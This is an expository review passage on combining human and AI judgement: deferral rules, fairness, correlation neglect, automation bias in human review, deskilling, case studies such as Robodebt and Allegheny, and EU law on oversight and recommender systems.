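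Telling staff what mix of cases to expect would be an easy precaution. Adding some ordinary cases to the ones they review might also help, though it would take staff time. To find out whether either works, a service would have to measure people's accuracy on the cases they receive, since their accuracy on a random sample may be a poor guide.

### When the rule inherits unfairness

A deferral rule can also treat groups differently even if it sends every case to the better decision-maker. Suppose that on hard cases the machine is right 75% of the time for both men and women, while a doctor is right 90% of the time for men and 70% for women. The rule sends men to the doctor and women to the machine. Neither group gets less accurate decisions than the machine alone would give, but accuracy is now 15 percentage points higher for men than for women. Whether to accept that gap is a value judgement,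 and training the rule only for accuracy creates the gap without anyone having made that judgement.

The bias is harder to detect if the labels come from the same people. When a designer measures a doctor's accuracy against past diagnoses by colleagues with the same blind spot, the doctor will seem most reliable on the cases they all get wrong, and the rule will send more of those cases to people. Checking a sample against an independent outcome, such as a biopsy, can reveal the shared errors.

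Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates to their training objective. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) object that this method needs to know each new patient's group, which a hospital may not have recorded. Their system trains a separate model for each group, then learns to use the image alone to choose among these models and a clinician. It can also combine several opinions. The designer sets a minimum share of cases for the models to handle, which limits the clinicians' workload.

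On four sets of medical images, the system scored higher than the earlier approach on a measure that penalises differences between groups, averaged over different levels of clinician involvement. It scored 97.2 against 93.6 on skin images, and 92.2 against 90.8 on one set of chest X-rays. But the clinicians were simulated, and they made random errors at a fixed rate that was the same for men and women and for White and non-White patients. Their accuracy differed by group only in the mammogram data, where it was 92% for patients aged 55 or under and 98% for older ones. The experiments therefore show that the system can compensate for a model's uneven performance, but they are little help in predicting what it would do with doctors who misjudge women or Black patients in consistent ways.

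### Cases that no routing can solve

Sometimes the person and the machine each have half of the information a decision requires. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four possible answers, where two yes-or-no facts determine which is right. In a medical version, software gets the first fact from a patient's vital signs, and a doctor learns the second by talking to the patient. Each can narrow four diseases down to two but must guess between them, so each is right half the time.

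No deferral rule can improve on this, because it only chooses whether the doctor or the software guesses. If the doctor instead tells the software what the patient said, the software can name the disease every time. In the researchers' experiments on synthetic data and data from real experts, asking for information this way did better than deferral when the experts could supply more than a verdict.

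## Combining a person's judgement with a machine's on the same case

Deferral uses only one judgement on each case. When a doctor reads a scan and also sees the software's assessment, both judgements can contribute to the diagnosis. In experiments on decision tasks, people and machines together have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, although in theory they should do better than either.

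### When errors overlap

Suppose a nurse and a program each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and each has an error variance of 1. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of

(1 + ρ) / 2

If a person's and a machine's estimates have equal error variance, averaging them halves that variance when their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 10% when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

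Averaging can also reduce accuracy if one estimate is much worse than the other. If the nurse's error variance is 4, the program's is 1, and the errors are independent, the plain average has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the program alone. Giving the program 80% of the weight reduces the variance to 0.8. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the nurse's estimate is zero, even though it contains information about the patient.

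Overlap also matters for yes-or-no judgements. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two positive results mean an 83.1% chance if their errors are independent, which may be enough to justify treatment. If they always mistake the same harmless shadows on the scan for disease, a second positive result leaves the chance at 6.5%.

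### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who treats an AI's result as independent confirmation, when both relied on the same shadow on a scan, is making a mistake called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model how much this mistake worsens decisions. In their model, the person and the AI each use some of the available clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable their own judgement and the AI's are, but treats the two as independent.

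Precision is one divided by the error variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. With T as the sum of all three, the average squared error of a person who neglects the overlap is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The second term is the penalty for the overlap. The table applies the model to a case where τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has 70% of the AI's clues:

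| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, neglecting the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The weakest AI makes the person's estimates worse, even though its advice contains new information, and the strongest AI does better alone. A person who neglects the overlap between their information and the AI's achieves complementarity (doing better together than either would alone) only if the AI's precision is between 0.8 and about 1.06. If the overlap were below 50%, even a weak AI would help. If it were above 75%, any AI strong enough to help the person would do better alone.

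Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. The second condition matters a great deal, because in the last column of the table a person who allows for the overlap beats the AI at every level. The model also gives a reason to train software to predict what people miss. A hospital might get more from the less accurate of two programs if that program uses records the radiologists never see.

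This result is theoretical, and the researchers leave it to others to measure the overlap in real tasks. As evidence that experts combine advice badly, they cite a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave AI predictions to radiologists. The predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining the predictions with what the radiologists already knew, and count the experiment as evidence for correlation neglect.

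### Why no fixed rule is safe

A designer could use a formula to combine the two judgements instead of leaving this to the person. The formula might average the two probabilities or adopt the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such formula is safe in every setting.

Peng and colleagues prove a theorem about formulas that combine judges' probabilities to answer yes-or-no questions, where the goal is to get as many right as possible. The theorem assumes that every judge is calibrated, so when a judge gives a probability of 80%, the answer turns out to be yes 80% of the time. The formula uses only these probabilities and involves no randomness. It counts as reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. The theorem shows that a reliable formula must always follow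 the same judge, except that it may follow another judge who is completely certain.

An invented example with two hospitals shows the problem. Each has 100 patients, and the person and the machine give the same probabilities of disease in both:

| Person | Machine | Patients | With the disease, hospital A | With the disease, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
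| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Both judges are calibrated at both hospitals, and each diagnoses 70 patients correctly. When they disagree, the one who says 80% is more confident, because 80% is further from an even chance than 40%. A formula that follows the more confident judge therefore diagnoses the disease in all 20 disputed patients. At hospital B all 20 have the disease, so the formula gets 80 patients right. It gets only 60 right at hospital A, fewer than either judge alone, because none of the disputed patients there has the disease. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% for each disputed patient, which leads to the same diagnoses.

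The probabilities can't show which hospital is which. Calibration describes how often a judge is right overall, but the machine's 80% means something quite different in cases where the person says 40%. For the same reason, a judge who is 95% sure is not a safe exception to the theorem.

The theorem still leaves several ways to combine judgements. One judge can make all the decisions while the other corrects only errors it is certain about. If several judges make independent errors and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them, but nobody can guarantee that a person's errors are independent of a machine's. The most practical option is to collect data on how the person and the machine behave together. We could quickly distinguish the two hospitals from a record of past disagreements, and the methods for learning when to defer rely on the same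 kind of data.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every measure of success. If probabilities are scored by squared error, the average of two is never worse than the worse of the two. And since the theorem is about guarantees, it doesn't show how often real settings resemble hospital A.

### What a combination has to get right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out what to count in such a record. For each case, an analyst writes 1 or 0 for whether the person's first answer was right, then does the same for the machine's answer and the final decision. So 101 is a case where the person was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision was right. The combination is more accurate than both if

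P(101) + P(001) > P(010) + P(110)

P(011) + P(001) > P(100) + P(110)

In the first line, the left side is the probability that the final decision corrects an error by the machine, and the right side is the probability that it rejects a correct answer from the machine. The second line compares the same probabilities for the person. If people never depart from an answer that both gave, P(001) and P(110) are zero, and the result depends on whether disagreements tend to end in favour of whoever is right. The conditions are little more than a tally of these cases, but they show where a combination gains and loses.

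The researchers applied them to seven sets of clinical data. In all seven, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts:

| Task | First answer correct | AI correct | Final decision correct | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
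| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The final decision beat both the clinicians' first answers and the AI in the last three tasks, which are also the three where the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI.

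Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in those tasks the clinicians lost much more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, which suggests a different explanation. They seldom gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but they usually stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right. On the knee scans, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong only 5% of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right in 95% of cases instead of 77%.

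These were not controlled experiments, and the AI was simulated in five of the seven tasks. The large gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. That gain includes ten decisions where the orthopaedist's first answer and the AI were both wrong but the final decision was right, which suggests that some of the improvement came from looking at the image again.

### What experiments have found

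The most comprehensive evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
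|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| With the better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
| With the better of the two, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but whichever of the two was better would have done better still alone. In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or images. Only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, too few to establish a gain, although the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In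 most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. The meta-analysis illustrates this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have reached by always accepting its answer.

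The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages do not reliably predict how any particular system will perform. The experiments also predate current AI models. If newer models outperform people more often, the −0.54 is the more relevant figure for decisions, unless people now use advice better than they did then.

Participants in these studies may not have had much chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study gave participants about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten included conditions with such feedback. When participants got explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When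 participants got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48.

This fits the no-free-lunch theorem, because people learn from feedback whether they or the machine tends to be right when the two disagree. The evidence is tentative, however, because none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. In real work, feedback may also be slow or missing, as it is for a judge who jails a defendant.

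### Five ways to present the machine's judgement

The simplest design shows the person the model's prediction, often with a confidence score. The score is meant to help people decide when to rely on the model, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that including it made no significant difference. A confidence score describes how often the model is right in general, but the person needs to know how often it is right when its prediction differs from their own.

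Explanations also made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, though they should let people spot faulty reasoning. Amin and colleagues, citing a 2021 study by Bansal and others, report that explanations don't appear to reduce overreliance on AI and may even increase it. A fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Campagner and colleagues would rather show people how reliable the model is on similar cases, or offer an alternative diagnosis to consider.

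Asking for the person's view first keeps the AI from influencing it and creates a record of two separate judgements. Buçinca and others (2021) tested this kind of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, and the clinicians who kept their wrong answers had all answered first. All seven clinical studies used this order, so we can't tell from them whether another would have worked better.

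Some newer designs don't require people to judge when to trust the AI. In earlier work by Straitouri and others, software offers a set of likely answers and the person must pick one of them. The person's accuracy is then

P(correct answer is in the set) × P(person picks it, if it is there)

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time and the software's top choice is right 80% of the time. If the software instead offers a short list that contains the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, and the doctor picks it from those lists 90% of the time, together they are right in 85.5% of cases. A longer list would include the correct diagnosis more often but would also give the doctor more wrong options to choose from.

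Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to a series of decisions. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a 10-by-10 grid and the player puts out one burning square at a time. An AI scored every possible move from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only moves that scored within about ε of the best. At ε = 0 the AI in effect plays alone, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any burning square.

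The researchers tried many values of ε over 16,000 games. At the best value, around 0.1, players scored about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone, measured by how many squares caught fire. People playing alone had done much worse than the AI, and combinations usually fail when that is the case.

The method avoids the no-free-lunch problem by using data on how people and the AI perform together. Since ε can be set so that either the person or the AI decides alone, a well-chosen value should do no worse on average than either. But the advantage over the AI was small, and choosing the best of many settings may have exaggerated it. The result also comes from one simple game. A doctor limited to a short list could not choose a diagnosis that the software had wrongly left out, even with strong evidence for it, so a medical version would need a way to override the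 list.

### Choosing between combining, splitting and automating

A designer can compare the options using a few hundred cases that the person and the machine have judged separately and whose outcomes are known. The share of cases in which at least one of them was right is the highest accuracy that choosing between their answers could achieve. If that share is barely above the accuracy of the better of the two, their errors overlap too much for combining their answers to be worthwhile.

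Automation makes sense when the machine is more accurate, the person adds no information, and the recorded outcome covers everything that matters. Alur and colleagues' test can check whether the person adds information. The bail study didn't meet the condition on outcomes, because it recorded only missed court dates. If the person and the machine are better at different types of case, and software can tell those types apart in advance, dividing the cases with a deferral rule is usually preferable to combining both judgements on every case, because it saves staff time.

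Combining the two judgements is most useful when the person knows things the machine doesn't and nobody can predict in which cases that knowledge will matter. It takes the person's time on every case. At the prices in the earlier deferral example, adding a person to an automated system has to raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points to pay for itself. Adding software to a decision that a person already makes costs much less, so a smaller gain can justify it.

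A statistical method can combine the two judgements, so the person does not have to. Berger and colleagues note that the gains from combining independent judgements by people and AI in this way are well documented. A hospital could have its doctors record their opinions before they see the software's, and train a model on past cases to weigh the two. Where a person must make the final decision for legal or ethical reasons, the fair comparison is between that person with AI advice and the same person working alone, and the evidence for AI advice is much better on that comparison.

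Before adopting a combined system, the designer should try it on live cases with quick feedback and judge it by the later cases, after people have had time to learn. The designer should repeat the test whenever the model changes. Amin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bansal and others in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the human-AI team less accurate, because people relied on the AI too much.

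## Keeping human review effective

Under human review, the machine's decision stands unless a person changes it. When the decision is right, a reviewer who reads the file carefully and one who never opens it both sign it off, and the record doesn't show which of them checked it. An organisation can therefore assign a reviewer to every case and still have no protection against the machine's errors.

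*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for real control. The system's behaviour must respond to the person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A benefits officer who can comment on a refusal but cannot stop it does not meet the first condition. The second is not met when a manager approves 500 refusals with one click, without knowing how the software reached them.

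Even a reviewer who meets both conditions may introduce more mistakes than they correct. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, therefore treats human review as a control that itself needs testing.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a machine is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer catches 40% of the 50 errors, which removes 20. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 new errors. Review therefore raises the total number of errors from 50 to 58.5. It would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than 20 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 2.1%.

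If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions they overturn, review reduces errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

This becomes harder to satisfy as the machine improves. The same reviewer, with a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful overturn rate of 3%, would have these effects on different machines:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors with review | Wrongful overturn rate at which review breaks even |
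|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 144 | 10% |
| 95% | 50 | 58.5 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 35.7 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who was valuable when the system was new can do harm after an upgrade unless they become more reluctant to overturn the system's decisions.

The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but some may be worse than others. If all 1,000 cases are refusals of a benefit, the reviewer gets money to 20 families who were entitled to it and to 28.5 who were not. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as a wrongful payment should keep this reviewer, because the 20 corrected refusals then count as 100, against 28.5 for the wrongful payments. The agency should choose that weight before it sees the results.

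### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite having enough evidence to reject it. It can lead a radiologist to overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it (an error of omission), or to order a biopsy of a harmless shadow because the software marked it, even though earlier scans show the same shadow (an error of commission).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without help. It also reports that people defer more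 when an answer is harder to verify.

Time pressure also makes human review less effective. A reviewer who has to clear 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the reviewer can read only 48 and has to sign the other 152 without checking them.

Training reviewers helps only partly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Green connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation adopts software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The software also takes over the routine work they used to practise on.

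Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That is plausible for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court, because nothing in the file can settle the question. Review should work much better when the reviewer can check the answer. A clerk, for example, can see in seconds whether software has copied a date of birth correctly.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. Once they had the software, the centres used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the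 three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

The share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience, so they had already learned to work alone. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

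The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or changes in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill in Norway. Their 13 doctors carried out 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The figures are the shares of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

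| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's results were almost the same before and after AI. Some of these doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

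Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian measure left out the smallest polyps. The Polish conditions are more relevant to human review, because a reviewer works with the machine every week and still has to notice when it is wrong.

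### Blame without power

Detroit police arrested a Black man based on an incorrect facial recognition match. Green describes this as the first known case of its kind in the United States. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline.

The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so better reviewers could not have made it a sound basis for arrests. At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches would be wrong and four right. Even if officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones, they would confirm about ten wrong matches and four right ones, so about 70% of the confirmed matches would be wrong.

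Cases like this led Green to argue that oversight rules can legitimise bad algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency whose software attracts criticism can reply that an official makes the final decision. If officials cannot reliably catch the software's errors, it does as much harm as before, but the agency faces less scrutiny and can blame a junior official.

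Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing because judges keep their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. He replies that a score has no purpose if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs to be accurate and fair in its own right.

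He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and to get public approval before they use it. His point about blame holds even where reviewers are good at their jobs, because they don't choose the software or their workload. His claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight is too broad, because some reviewers have corrected a faulty system in practice.

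### Child-welfare screeners who rejected faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of administrative records in a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

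A glitch then caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs and display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others investigated.

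Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They were more sceptical of mandatory labels applied by mistake, but still investigated 57% of those cases, compared with 66% of all cases with the label.

The study is limited because many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and a correct score is only a prediction. But it covers trained staff making real decisions, and they clearly did not follow the tool blindly. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call, could look up the original records and had time to do so. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later may not do as well, especially if they rarely practise without a score.

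### Robodebt

Australia removed most of this kind of checking from its welfare system under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Software took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with the income they had declared while on benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would therefore calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though the person had correctly declared no income.

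Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Adding a reviewer at the end would have achieved little unless that person had the fortnightly pay records, not just the averaged figure, and the authority to cancel the debt.

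### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers most need information that doesn't come from the machine, because otherwise they have nothing to check its output and case summary against. The Allegheny workers could find correct information in the original records even when the tool had misread it. Reviewers also keep some independence by recording a provisional decision before they see the machine's answer.

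A manager can work out how much time reviewers need by timing some full reviews. If staff can properly review only 48 of 200 cases a day, it is better to choose those 48 well and admit that the machine decides the rest.

Authority means being able to change the decision before it takes effect. *VITAL* lists badly placed approval gates among the things that weaken review. If a reviewer restores a cancelled benefit a month later, the family may already have missed its rent.

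Agreeing with the algorithm should also take about as much effort as disagreeing. Many systems let a reviewer accept with one click but require a written explanation for an override, which encourages acceptance. A designer could ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides. A useful reason names a fact that someone else can verify, such as "the employer's letter gives 3 May as the last day of work", whereas a reviewer could write "I agree with the assessment" without opening the file.

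Requiring a second opinion on overrides can reduce errors. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer overturns 48.5 decisions. Suppose a colleague checks only those, approving 90% of the justified overrides and blocking two-thirds of the unjustified ones. Review then removes 18 errors and adds 9.5, so the total falls to 41.5, fewer than the machine makes alone. But this gain could disappear if the extra step discourages the first reviewer from questioning decisions at all.

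Rotating staff between reviewing the machine's output and deciding cases without it gives them practice and lets managers see whether unaided performance is slipping. This may not be enough to preserve skill, since the Polish doctors already alternated between days with and without AI. Moving people between teams also makes it easier to notice when one office habitually approves everything.

Someone also has to watch the system as a whole, because a reviewer who sees one refusal at a time may correct several without realising that they share a cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes oversight as both monitoring a system and intervening in it, and argues that designers have neglected how the overseer's job is organised.

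### Testing the reviewers

To measure a catch rate, an organisation needs cases where it knows the machine's answer is wrong. It can add a few to the review queue and remove them before anyone acts on them, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Past mistakes found on appeal make better test cases than invented ones, which are often too obvious. Test cases should also be rare, because people's accuracy can change with the mix of cases, as Pesenti and colleagues found when they had people sort galaxies.

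Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Measuring how often reviewers wrongly overturn the machine's correct decisions takes even more cases. To distinguish a rate of 3% from the break-even rate of 2.1%, the organisation would have to follow up about 1,400 of these decisions. Measuring a team will usually be more practical than measuring an individual.

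Organisations may be tempted to use the agreement rate instead, because they can calculate it without knowing any right answers. Some of the guidance in Green's survey warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should consider the decisions solely automated. But agreement is only a proxy for careful review. These three reviewers all agree with the machine in about 95% of the 1,000 cases:

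| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct decisions overturned, out of 950 | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| From the earlier example | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Overturns cases at random | 2.4 | 46.1 | 93.7 |

Reviewers could meet a target for disagreement by overturning decisions at random, or a target for the catch rate by overturning every decision. The organisation therefore needs to track both the disagreement rate and the catch rate. It should also change the seeded cases regularly so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

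### Supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, so the people who supervise them may have to judge a long plan before the agent acts on it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether AI assistance makes people better at this and other safety-related tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. One form of assistance offered three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the question into parts and filled in many of the answers. People were less accurate with either form on detailed unsafe plans, where the majority view of three people was correct 89.7% of the time without assistance, 81.2% with the first form and 84.9% with the second.

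People became better at recognising safe plans, so an overall accuracy figure could hide the loss. Across all the tasks, their accuracy on questions that the AI model got wrong fell from about 36% to 21% or 22%, which suggests that the assistance made them repeat the model's mistakes. The comparisons are observational and don't prove that the assistance caused the decline. Shi and colleagues recommend testing assistance that provides evidence without the model's verdict. In an earlier fact-checking study, this kind of assistance led to more appropriate reliance. A team that adds an AI assistant for its reviewers should measure again what share of problems they catch.

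### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

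Green objects that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the machine's decisions without examining them. European data protection authorities had already advised that a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a loan applicant's score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Scoring therefore stays within Article 22 even when a bank employee makes the final decision, if that employee almost always follows the score. How much reliance counts as "strong" is still open to dispute.

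Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

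For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each person rejects 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the two-person check will stop 64% of them. If the second person knows what the first decided, the improvement could be much smaller.

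These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a minimum catch rate or a limit on wrongful overturning, so a reviewer could have all the training and authority the law requires and still raise the number of errors from 50 to 58.

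## Meeting the law on engagement-driven design

In 2026, European regulators and American courts began to treat the design of a feed as a legal matter separate from the posts in it. Their conclusions so far carry different weight. The EU has issued preliminary findings, which companies can still contest. Juries in California and New Mexico have reached verdicts against Meta. Meta has also settled with most US states, ending their lawsuit without a ruling on whether their allegations were true.

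### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows companies to rank posts by engagement but makes them explain and check what they do. Article 27 requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform that weights comments 15 times as heavily as likes would have to disclose that comments count for more, but not the exact ratio.

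The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess at least once a year the risks their design creates, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing their recommender systems. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

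A company needs more than engagement figures to meet Articles 34 and 35. Before launching a change expected to raise watch time, a team would need to measure, for example, how much the change increases teenagers' use after midnight and how many of them see long runs of dieting videos. It would then have to act on the results.

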